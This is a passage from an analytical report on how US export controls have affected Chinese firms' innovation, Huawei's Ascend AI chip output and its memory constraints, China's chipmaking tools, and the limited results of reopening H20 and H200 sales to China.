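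Some blacklisted firms shrank by much more. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used accounts from 2012 to 2024, including those of privately held companies. It found that blacklisting reduced revenue by 58 percent, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent on average over five years. The fall in revenue grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth. Profits and solvency did not change significantly, so the firms became smaller without clearly becoming more likely to fail.

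These figures cover only the 149 of 1,227 blacklisted Chinese firms that had enough data, including at least three years of reports after blacklisting. That requirement leaves out firms that collapsed quickly, which would make the controls look too weak. The figures could also make the controls look too strong, because a blacklisted company can move its business to a new affiliate under another name. Revenue would then collapse in the original company's accounts while the same engineers kept working at the affiliate. Albertson and colleagues say they cannot systematically observe such moves.

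### Why the results differ

| Study | Control | Comparison firms | Research spending | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on goods | Importers of dropped goods | Up | Up |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, 2013–2019 | Matched by patent history | Not studied | Down |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List, 2018–2022 | Matched by productivity, subsidies and other traits | No clear change | Not studied |
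| Hu and colleagues | Entity List | Other manufacturers, unmatched | Up relative to firm size | Little or no change |

The kind of control probably explains most of the gap between the first two rows. An importer that lost access to an American lathe in 2007 could still work with American engineers and had not been publicly named as a threat. Suppliers need a licence to provide nearly any American technology to a firm on the Entity List, and the firm's partners and customers may cut ties out of caution. A rule on goods mostly creates demand for substitutes, while blacklisting also cuts the firm off from people who could help develop them.

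When studies of the same list disagree, the choice of comparison firms matters more. Hayakawa and Yang found that the US government was more likely to blacklist productive firms and firms with large subsidies. Such firms might have expanded their research anyway, so a study that compares them with ordinary manufacturers will tend to overstate the effect of blacklisting. Hu and colleagues did not correct for this selection. But Anwar and colleagues used matching and still found an increase, so selection cannot be the whole explanation.

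Timing may explain some of the remaining disagreement. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* (Yu, Wang and Zhang) covers listed companies from 2010 to 2017 and finds that controls reduced innovation in the short term but pushed companies to spend more on their own research in the long run. If that pattern holds, a study that stops one year after blacklisting will miss the increase. But the firms in the 2007 study increased their research within two years, so delay does not explain all of the disagreement.

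The more recent studies also cover the years of the tariff war, which hit many Chinese exporters just as the Entity List was growing. Research on those tariffs is similarly divided. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence*, found that American tariffs lowered Chinese patent filings, while Li, Liu and Yuan (2025), in *The Effect of the U.S.–China Trade War on Chinese Corporate Innovation*, found that the tariffs were associated with higher research spending. A firm under pressure may well spend more on research and still produce fewer inventions, at least for a while, so studies of spending and studies of patents could appear to contradict each other even if both are accurate.

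If Beijing pays a blacklisted firm to do more research, critics can fairly attribute that research to the control. But the increase then depends on Beijing's budget, and Hayakawa and Yang doubt that the state can keep paying as the blacklist grows. Much of the evidence about how blacklisted firms behave also comes from samples of publicly traded companies, which exclude Huawei, the firm at the centre of China's effort to replace Nvidia.

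### Gains among suppliers

The two main studies reach different conclusions about the firms that a control hits directly, but both find that firms further up the supply chain invent more. Liu and colleagues used tax invoices to find Chinese companies that sold to the affected importers and made the kinds of goods that the 2007 rule covered. These suppliers' patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 361 percent, while their other applications did not clearly change. This increase also started from a tiny base. About 2 in 100 suppliers had filed a related application in a given year, and the rule added about 4 more.

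Another weakness is that the invoices begin in 2014, so the team had to assume that a firm's suppliers that year had also been its suppliers in 2007. A Chinese company that invented a good substitute in 2010 and won customers with it would count as an affected supplier, but one that tried and failed would probably not appear in the invoices. This could make the effect look larger than it was.

Cao and colleagues traced supply links through patent citations rather than sales. They called a technology field upstream if patents in the blacklisted firms' fields often cited it. Chinese firms in a field filed about 5 percent more patents when the share of its citations that came from the blacklisted firms' fields was ten percentage points higher. Firms in downstream fields, which build on the blacklisted firms' fields, filed fewer. Han, Jiang and Mei found the same pattern, according to a summary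 in Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*. Liu, Ruan and Zheng's own preliminary results show that the share prices of blacklisted firms' Chinese suppliers rose when the US announced a blacklisting, presumably because investors expected the suppliers to take business from American rivals.

This is the best statistical support for the view that controls cause domestic substitution, and it fits the economic argument that tool controls shift induced innovation to upstream firms, which in the chip industry make tools, materials and parts. But the upstream gains Cao and colleagues found were in patents overall. The estimated gain in high-technology patents was close to zero, and the estimate for patents filed abroad was too uncertain to show a gain.

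### What patents leave out

A patent applicant does not have to manufacture anything, let alone manufacture it cheaply and in volume. China could file thousands of patents on stacked memory without having a factory that produces high-bandwidth memory with few enough defects to sell. Patent counts are an even poorer measure of the ability to build an EUV machine, because much of what ASML and its suppliers know is trade secrets and practical skill, which nobody patents. A simple count also gives a better clamp the same weight as a working light source. Weighting patents by citations helps, but citations take years to build up.

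A fall in filings can also have more than one cause. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) suggests that the shrinking American market gave Chinese technology companies that depended on it less incentive to innovate, so they filed fewer patents abroad. But a company can also invent as much as before and file less to keep its work secret. Patent offices publish applications, so a blacklisted firm working on a forbidden technology has reason not to file. Chinese supercomputer centres similarly stopped submitting their machines to the Top500. Some of the fall that Cao and colleagues measured could come from firms hiding inventions rather than making fewer, and their data cannot separate the two.

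The 2007 results are also an uncertain guide to the controls since 2022. The earlier rule covered goods such as lathes, ball bearings and optical fibre, and the study's broad trade categories include headphones and laptops. One controlled category contained instruments for checking semiconductor wafers, but the categories officials dropped included optical instruments for inspecting wafers, so the study cannot isolate chipmaking tools. Chinese firms also kept importing a good part of the controlled goods, whereas the 2022 rules come close to a ban for Chinese-owned factories that make advanced chips.

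Harsher rules give Chinese firms a stronger motive to find substitutes, but also leave them less to learn from. Cao and colleagues found that blacklisting did less harm in sectors where Chinese firms were already close to the American level. They estimate that the harm disappears where Chinese firms file about a fifth of the two countries' most valuable patents, those filed in the United States, Europe and Japan at once. This suggests that in fields where China is further behind, such as EUV lithography, harsher rules will probably set Chinese firms back overall, at least for the first few years.

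Researchers can't directly repeat these studies for the October 2022 rules, because the rules cover all of China and leave no unaffected Chinese firms for comparison. They could compare industries that need advanced chips with industries that don't, but the AI boom has increased research in the first group independently of the rules. This breaks the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. For AI chips, counts of what Chinese factories produce are more direct evidence than any of these estimates.

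## How much AI computing power China makes for itself

China has a domestic AI chip industry, but it is small and not yet independent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with less than 4 percent of the total computing power of the chips Nvidia ships that year. About a third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in afterwards.

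### From the Entity List to the Ascend 950

Huawei was designing AI chips before the United States restricted it. In 2018 it released CANN, the software that programmers use to run models on its Ascend chips, a year before the US put the company on the Entity List. TSMC made the first Ascend chips but stopped after the American licensing rule of 2020. Huawei then had chip designs but no advanced factory to make them, like the Russian companies in 2022. Unlike them, it could turn to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker.

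In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Klement (2026), in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, takes the phone as proof that the sanctions failed, because it appeared only 11 months after they took effect. But SMIC had already made 7-nanometre chips before the October 2022 sanctions, so the phone was new evidence only that it could make them in quantity.

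A phone processor is also much easier to make than an AI chip because it is smaller. Defects land roughly at random on a silicon wafer, so a larger piece of silicon (a "die") is more likely to contain one. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 percent of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density.

Huawei secretly kept using TSMC to make its AI chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the controls. They put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Most of the 2024 chips were 910Bs, which have one die, and 653,000 of the 2025 chips were 910Cs, which have two. Those shipments required roughly 2 to 2.2 million dies,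 or up to 2.8 million if a fifth failed in packaging. SMIC made some of the dies, but TSMC's alone would have been enough for every Ascend chip shipped in those two years.

The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was foreign too. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks before the American limits took effect, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between 2 December 2024, when the US announced the limits, and the deadline for full compliance. Patel and colleagues blame the US government and the press for signalling the limits months ahead, the mistake that economic models of coercion warn against. Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 is therefore better evidence of gaps in the controls than of China's ability to do without foreign suppliers.

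The Ascend 950, in production since early 2026, should rely much more on SMIC. It has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C has two of about 665. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about 35 percent of the smaller dies would work, compared with 18 percent of the larger ones. But the new chip has 40 percent less silicon for computing than the old one, which is one of the sacrifices Huawei made to move production to China.

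### Epoch AI's count for 2026

Huawei publishes no production figures, so Epoch AI estimated how many chips each supply of memory could support. It started with the remaining stockpile, assuming that Huawei had received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes per stack. Huawei's production to the end of 2025 would have used about 122 million gigabytes, including memory lost in failed packages. The remaining 45 million or so could equip about 280,000 working 910Cs. Memory smuggled in during 2025 left enough extra memory in the stockpile for another 150,000, for a total of 430,000.

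Epoch AI based its figure for the 950PR, one of two versions of the new chip, on a press report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000. This version probably uses a slower kind of memory that ChangXin (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, already produces in volume. The other version, the 950DT, needs HBM. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, can supply enough HBM for 240,000 chips, and that smugglers can supply enough for 80,000.

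The last column below converts the chips to H100-equivalents. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and an Ascend 950 about 1,000 trillion, so each 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100. The 910C cannot work with 8-bit numbers directly, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's total implies a rating of about 0.79 for the 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
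|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and smuggling | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips will provide the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, or 3.8 percent of Nvidia's total. Using the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei raises that share to only 6 percent. Chips with foreign memory provide more than two-fifths of Huawei's total computing power, and chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provide about a seventh.

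The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, assumed a price of $15 a gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. The total is better supported because the Wall Street Journal separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

Huawei's own announcements are also consistent with a high estimate of its chip production. In September 2026 it said it had deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes" of 910Cs, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A supernode links many chips so tightly that they work almost as one machine. The 910C version has 384 chips, so 1,000 of them hold about 384,000. That is plausible if Huawei made 653,000 910Cs in 2025. It is hard to reconcile with a widely reported estimate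 of 200,000 Ascend chips for that year, which Patel and colleagues also reject. 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, says the 1,000 supernodes use the newer 950, but 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, agrees with TechNode that they use the 910C.

### Memory is the limit now

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and the chips must reread the model's stored numbers from memory for each piece. Slow memory therefore leaves the processor idle. It matters less in the first stage, when the model reads the user's prompt, because the chips do much more arithmetic for every byte they fetch. Huawei designed the 950PR for this stage. Its memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, half the rate of the 910C's, while the 950DT's delivers 4 terabytes a second.

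An earlier forecast for 2026 was too low because of this design. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. They expected there to be enough Chinese HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which is close to Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000. But they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and half of Huawei's chips for 2026 now use it. The shortage did lead to innovation, as economists would expect, though the resulting chip is suited to fewer tasks.

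Patel and colleagues calculated that, with unlimited memory, SMIC's factories could have supported more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That is the highest of the serious production estimates, equivalent to about 4 million H100s, or 17 percent of Nvidia's output. It assumes that SMIC would allocate the necessary wafers to the Ascend and that enough dies would work. Even if the true figure were half as large, Huawei would still be losing more output to the limit on foreign memory than it produces.

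Prices point to the same shortage. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). One planned DeepSeek data centre would take 160,000 of these chips, half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei admits that it cannot keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

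The shortage should ease as CXMT expands. SemiAnalysis expects the company to start processing 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 65 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2028, down from 75 percent in 2026, because other Chinese chip designers want it too.

| Epoch AI's scenario | Huawei (million H100-equivalents) | Share of Nvidia's output |
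|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 0.88 | Under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 0.12 | About 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM added | About 11 | About 11% |
| 2030, optimistic Chinese HBM production | 12 to 18 | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

So two years of rapid expansion at CXMT would do little more than replace the foreign memory and the slower memory that Huawei uses now. Huawei could exceed the 2028 figure by continuing to make chips like the 950PR, although its published plans do not include any. The smuggling scenario is included only to test the conclusion, since it would require more than $40 billion of smuggled memory in one year. For 2030, Epoch AI has only a rough calculation, in which China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026 and Huawei makes only a chip whose specifications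 are still unknown.

### Chip performance will be the limit later

Epoch AI splits the gap in computing power between Nvidia and Huawei, if Huawei relies on Chinese HBM, into two factors: how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power each gets per gigabyte. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its total is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in HBM falls to 11 times, but its advantage per gigabyte rises to 9 times, so its total is still about 100 times Huawei's.

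The second factor grows because SMIC cannot make its transistors much smaller. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase density by about 20 percent. Without EUV machines, further gains will be increasingly expensive.

Huawei nevertheless plans to release a new Ascend chip every year from 2027 to 2030: the 960, 970, 980 and 990. In September 2026 it moved the 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, and promised twice the computing power of the 950. The 960PR will follow in the third quarter, with double the expected speed on 4-bit numbers, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026). Huawei is now aiming for a sevenfold gain over two generations, according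 to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), an updated summary of Epoch AI's research.

Since the transistors will hardly shrink, most of that gain must come from putting more silicon in each chip and using lower-precision arithmetic. More silicon per chip means more defects and more expensive packaging failures. Nvidia is also enlarging its chips, but with denser silicon, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's per-chip advantage to grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold in 2027. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024.

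Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its planned 950 system links 8,192 chips, although 董 notes that the working machine it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024. Nvidia's standard rack links only 72, but any two of them can communicate at full speed. In Huawei's larger system, data passing between distant chips must share connections that may be congested, and Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows real work.

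For the longer term, Huawei is betting on LogicFolding, a technique that stacks two layers of processor circuits to fit twice as many transistors in the same area. It is starting with phone chips, where failures cost less. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of all two-layer phone stacks would work, but only about 1 percent of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. The first Ascend AI chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips with much smaller transistors in 2028.

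### The shortfall in years

Because world AI capacity is growing fast, a large ratio can correspond to a fairly short lag. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, it takes about 2.7 years to grow 25-fold (ln 25 ÷ ln 3.3 = 3.22 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 2.7). Huawei's production in 2026 would then match Nvidia's from about 2.7 years earlier.

The lag does not depend much on Huawei's exact share. If the share were 6 percent, the lag would be 2.4 years. What counts as Huawei's own production matters more. If only chips with Chinese HBM count, the gap is 200-fold, which converts to a lag of 4.4 years. The growth rate matters as much. Epoch AI's forecasts for Nvidia imply growth of only about 2.1-fold a year from 2026 to 2028, and at that rate a 25-fold gap also takes about 4.4 years to cover.

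Huawei's lag is therefore longer when measured by how long it will take to match Nvidia's current output than by how long ago Nvidia made as much as Huawei does now. Even in the optimistic scenario, Huawei makes fewer H100-equivalents in 2030 than Nvidia does in 2026, which would put it more than four years behind. Somala and Bye likewise expect Huawei to stay around four years behind in both chip performance and total production until 2030.

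Neither lag measures how far China is behind in AI, because the figures cover one year's production and Chinese developers also use chips they imported, smuggled or rented abroad. The figures also cover only Huawei and Nvidia. Google and other American companies design their own AI chips too, so the gap between the two countries' industries is larger than the gap between the two companies.

H100-equivalents also measure only peak arithmetic performance. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM is 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028, two to three times its share of arithmetic performance. But Huawei's software, CANN, is less mature than Nvidia's equivalent and leaves more of each chip idle, though that could change quickly. According to 李, Huawei says its new networking lets a 100,000-chip cluster achieve 35 percent of its peak performance, up from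 20 percent. If so, the same chips would do 75 percent more work.

A lag in years is also the wrong measure for a danger that requires a fixed amount of computing. On paper, 880,000 H100-equivalents is enough for eight clusters of 100,000 H100s. More than two-fifths of that total comes from 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training, but the rest would still be enough for a government willing to pay for one large training run.

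### Other Chinese chipmakers

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of Chinese AI chip production, measured in computing power. On that assumption, all Chinese companies together would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, nearly 5 percent of Nvidia's output. Counting all of them instead of Huawei alone shortens the 2.7-year lag by only about two months.

CSIS's May 2026 paper on localisation describes a broader industry, in which Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips and at least nine Chinese companies, including Baidu and Cambricon, have passed 10,000 chips in shipments or orders. These counts overstate the industry's size. Alibaba's chip is supposedly comparable to Nvidia's H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's rated performance, so 100,000 of them would equal about 15,000 H100s. The smaller companies make it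 harder to stop the industry by restricting any one firm, but they compete with Huawei for the same Chinese memory.

### Chipmaking tools and EUV

The CSIS paper's argument that the controls sped up domestic substitution has stronger support for chipmaking tools than for chips. Chinese companies now supply 40 percent of the home market for machines that etch silicon or deposit thin films on it. Naura, the best known of them, reportedly supplies 60 percent of one type of furnace on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines. American toolmakers told CSIS in 2025 that their sales in China were still growing, but much more slowly than they would have been if Chinese factories had not been phasing out American machines.

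CSIS acknowledges that these gains are probably concentrated in older generations of chips. Joanna Chiao, an analyst at the market research firm TrendForce, told Electronics360 that the controls have hindered China's progress in wafer manufacturing and advanced packaging. She says China is combining domestic research with stockpiling foreign machines. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei alone spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, rising from almost nothing to the world's fourth-largest buyer in two years. Japan and the Netherlands often match new American rules months late or not at all, which gives Chinese factories time to order years' worth of machines. Much of the growth in Chinese chipmaking since 2022 has therefore depended on imported tools.

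EUV lithography is the largest gap in China's chipmaking. CSIS relays reports that a team of former ASML engineers has built an EUV machine in a secure Shenzhen laboratory, using parts from older ASML machines, but it mentions no chips made with the machine. Building one machine from second-hand parts also does not give China a supply of mirrors, lasers and other components to build many more. ASML needed more than a decade to get from its first prototypes to volume production. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines to be ready until after 2030.

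Some of the evidence for faster substitution is weaker than its headlines suggest. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, published in September 2026, attributes this finding to a "report", which is an analysis by the investment bank Morgan Stanley that the South China Morning Post had covered. Morgan Stanley classified 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. Companies working on technologies for which China depends on foreigners made up about a fifth of the listings in 2026, up from less than a tenth in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were in the chip supply chain.

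These figures show where Chinese investors and regulators are directing money. They do not measure production, and a company can list its shares long before it has a competitive product. They also do not separate the effect of the controls from the effects of Beijing's industrial policy or the AI boom. TechRadar adds that China might no longer need American hardware even if the restrictions ended overnight, but the listings cannot show this and the production counts contradict it.

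### What the controls sped up and what they blocked

The critics' strongest argument is that the controls increased demand for Chinese chips. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* calls Huawei the main beneficiary of the controls, because they removed its foreign competition and brought it Chinese customers. Huawei can now raise its prices by 60 percent and still sell everything it makes, which would be unlikely if Nvidia's best chips were freely available. Chinese toolmakers have gained customers in the same way. Huawei had started on AI chips by 2018, so the controls did not create its programme, but they very probably made it larger.

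The controls have held back Huawei's chip supply at each of the most important stages. They ended Huawei's open access to TSMC, kept EUV machines from SMIC and cut off most foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues conclude that without controls China would be running its models on Ascend chips at scale. But that comparison removes only the restrictions on supply. With no controls at all, many of the same customers would have bought from Nvidia, and Huawei might have been able to make 5 million chips but lacked buyers for them.

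Economic reasoning predicts this pattern when a government withholds both chips and tools. On present evidence, the controls have given China more reason to build an independent track but have also slowed its efforts to do so. Wessner, who also co-wrote the CSIS paper on localisation, similarly argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

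The limit on HBM should matter much less by 2028 if CXMT expands as planned, but the lack of EUV machines will probably hold SMIC back into the 2030s. Huawei is trying to get around the lack of EUV with LogicFolding, and the controls do not cover most of the bonding and alignment machines it requires. Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, saw China's share of its sales rise from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter.

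## What happened when chip sales to China were allowed again

If Chinese firms buy from Huawei because they cannot buy from Nvidia, letting Nvidia sell again should slow their switch to Huawei. The US allowed sales again twice, first of the H20 in July 2025 and then of the much more powerful H200 in January 2026. Neither decision restored Nvidia's earlier business in China, mainly because Beijing restricted what Chinese companies could buy.

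### The H20 in 2025

Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China for only three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Demand had been strong until then, with Nvidia selling $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter when the halt came.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that it had built in any back door, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. The security worry may have been sincere or a convenient reason to protect Huawei, but either way Beijing lost little by refusing such a weak chip.

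### The H200 in 2026

China gave up more computing power by refusing the H200 than by refusing the H20. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful, and the American conditions would have allowed sales of nearly a million of them. But a Chinese buyer needed permission from both governments. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs had told import agents H200s could not enter the country. Tang and Tran also cite reports that officials cautioned firms against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary, and that in some cases they approved imports only for firms that also bought a minimum amount of Chinese hardware, under a "70:30" ratio.

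By June, Beijing had told data centre operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, according to *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* by Georgetown University researcher Bresnick (2026). It had also reportedly told AI developers to run their models on Chinese chips, while it considered letting in H200s for advanced research. Bresnick notes that it had not yet approved any H200 imports. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

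Deliveries picked up a little that summer. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the internet company Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The US government had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. The Chinese government wanted the two companies to keep the rest outside the mainland, to support domestic chipmakers, and allowed them to use Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. The arrangement let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips while reserving most of the mainland market for Huawei and its Chinese rivals.

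In Washington, meanwhile, Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 exports faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, about 2 percent of its $107.6 billion in data centre sales worldwide. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of what the American conditions allowed.

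On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The halt could reflect Chinese import limits, political pressure in Washington or both. Jensen Huang returned as chief executive six days later, and lawmakers from both parties responded by calling for tighter control of China's access to chips (BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026)).

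EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* gives a much larger figure, about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, without citing a source. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If the $2.4 billion in sales had covered 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, but a supplier to a Chinese university quoted 437,350 yuan, or about $60,000, for one in October. There were also no large licensed sales before mid-July, according to Kessler's testimony. Either the estimate is far too high or most of those chips arrived by some other route.

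EconoTimes reported that quotes in mainland China for an eight-chip H200 server had roughly tripled in a year. That increase and the high price itself indicate that Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia's chips and could not get enough of them.

### How much of the market Nvidia still has

Huang says Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, and he has repeatedly complained that the controls forced the company to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes Nvidia's share before the summer deliveries as nearly zero. Yet the market research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, more than any other company's. Estimates from the brokerage Bernstein (ABC News, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026) and the firm TrendForce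 (Deng, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, 2026) fall in between.

| Estimate | What it covers | Foreign share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, 2025 | AI chips | Nvidia about 40% | Huawei about 40% |
| Bernstein, forecast for 2026 | AI chips | Nvidia about 8% | Huawei about 50% |
| TrendForce, 2025 | AI servers | All foreign suppliers 34% | All Chinese suppliers 66% |
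| TrendForce, forecast for 2026 | AI servers | All foreign suppliers 21% | All Chinese suppliers 79% |
| IDC, first half of 2026 | AI chips shipped | Nvidia 34% | Huawei 28% |

Almost none of the chips IDC counted can be licensed H200s, because Kessler still described exports as minimal two weeks after the period ended. According to the Reuters account in 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC did not say which Nvidia products it had counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, which Nvidia may not sell in China. The counted chips could be H20s that dealers already held, weaker models, smuggled chips or a mixture.

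Smuggling could account for a good part of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is roughly 750,000 chips, though over an unstated period. But the Straits Times describes the smuggling of Nvidia's best chips as modest.

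Huang and IDC could both be right. Nvidia's recorded sales to Chinese customers had nearly vanished. If Nvidia sells a chip to a server maker in Taiwan and a smuggler later takes it to Shenzhen, Nvidia does not record a Chinese sale, but a researcher who counts the chips arriving in China may include it. Huang also has a commercial reason to describe the loss as total.

IDC's chip count is a poor measure of computing power. If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were H20s, they would equal about 100,000 H100s, and Huawei would already have overtaken Nvidia in China, since its 572,000 chips equal 290,000 to 450,000 H100s. If the Nvidia chips were all B200s, they would equal about 1.5 million H100s, more than three times Huawei's total.

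The shift toward Chinese chips is clearer than their exact market share. IDC found that Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 percent from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from a little over 300,000 and nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers it tracks also grew. Bernstein and TrendForce both expected Nvidia or foreign suppliers to lose ground over the full year. Chinese chips continued to replace foreign ones even though permission to sell the H200 was in force for nearly all of the first half of 2026.

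### Why the reopening is a weak test

The reopening changed much less for Chinese buyers than the American announcements suggest. Few H200s reached the mainland, so the episode shows what happens when Washington permits sales and Beijing restricts them, not what happens when Chinese firms can buy freely. It is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that the chip controls alone drive substitution.

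Freer imports would probably not have reduced Huawei's output in 2026, because Huawei was already selling every chip it could make. Another 100,000 H200s would have gone to customers Huawei could not serve. Imports could still have lowered Huawei's prices, leaving it less money to invest, but that effect would take years to appear in production figures.

The American offer was also partial, since Washington withheld Nvidia's newest chips and kept its limits on chipmaking tools. Beijing turned down an older chip that came with a tariff and a requirement to disclose remote users, but it might have accepted a better one on easier terms.

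### Did Beijing want independence anyway?

Bresnick argues that China would have pursued its own chips whatever Washington did. Its plans predate the controls, and its leaders now follow two policies at once, buying foreign chips to stay competitive in AI while building an industry to replace them. Buying H200s for research and Ascends for running models fits that description well. If Bresnick is right, the controls caused little of China's shift to its own chips, and relaxing them mainly helps it stay competitive by buying foreign ones.

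The other explanation is that the earlier bans destroyed Beijing's trust in American supply, so permission came too late. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Beijing had switched to promoting domestic chips by the time Huang won approval for the H200. This resembles Park's model of the chip war, in which a buyer that has paid to adapt to a substitute has little reason to switch back. Washington's quick reversals over the H20 also gave Chinese officials reason to doubt that any permission would last.

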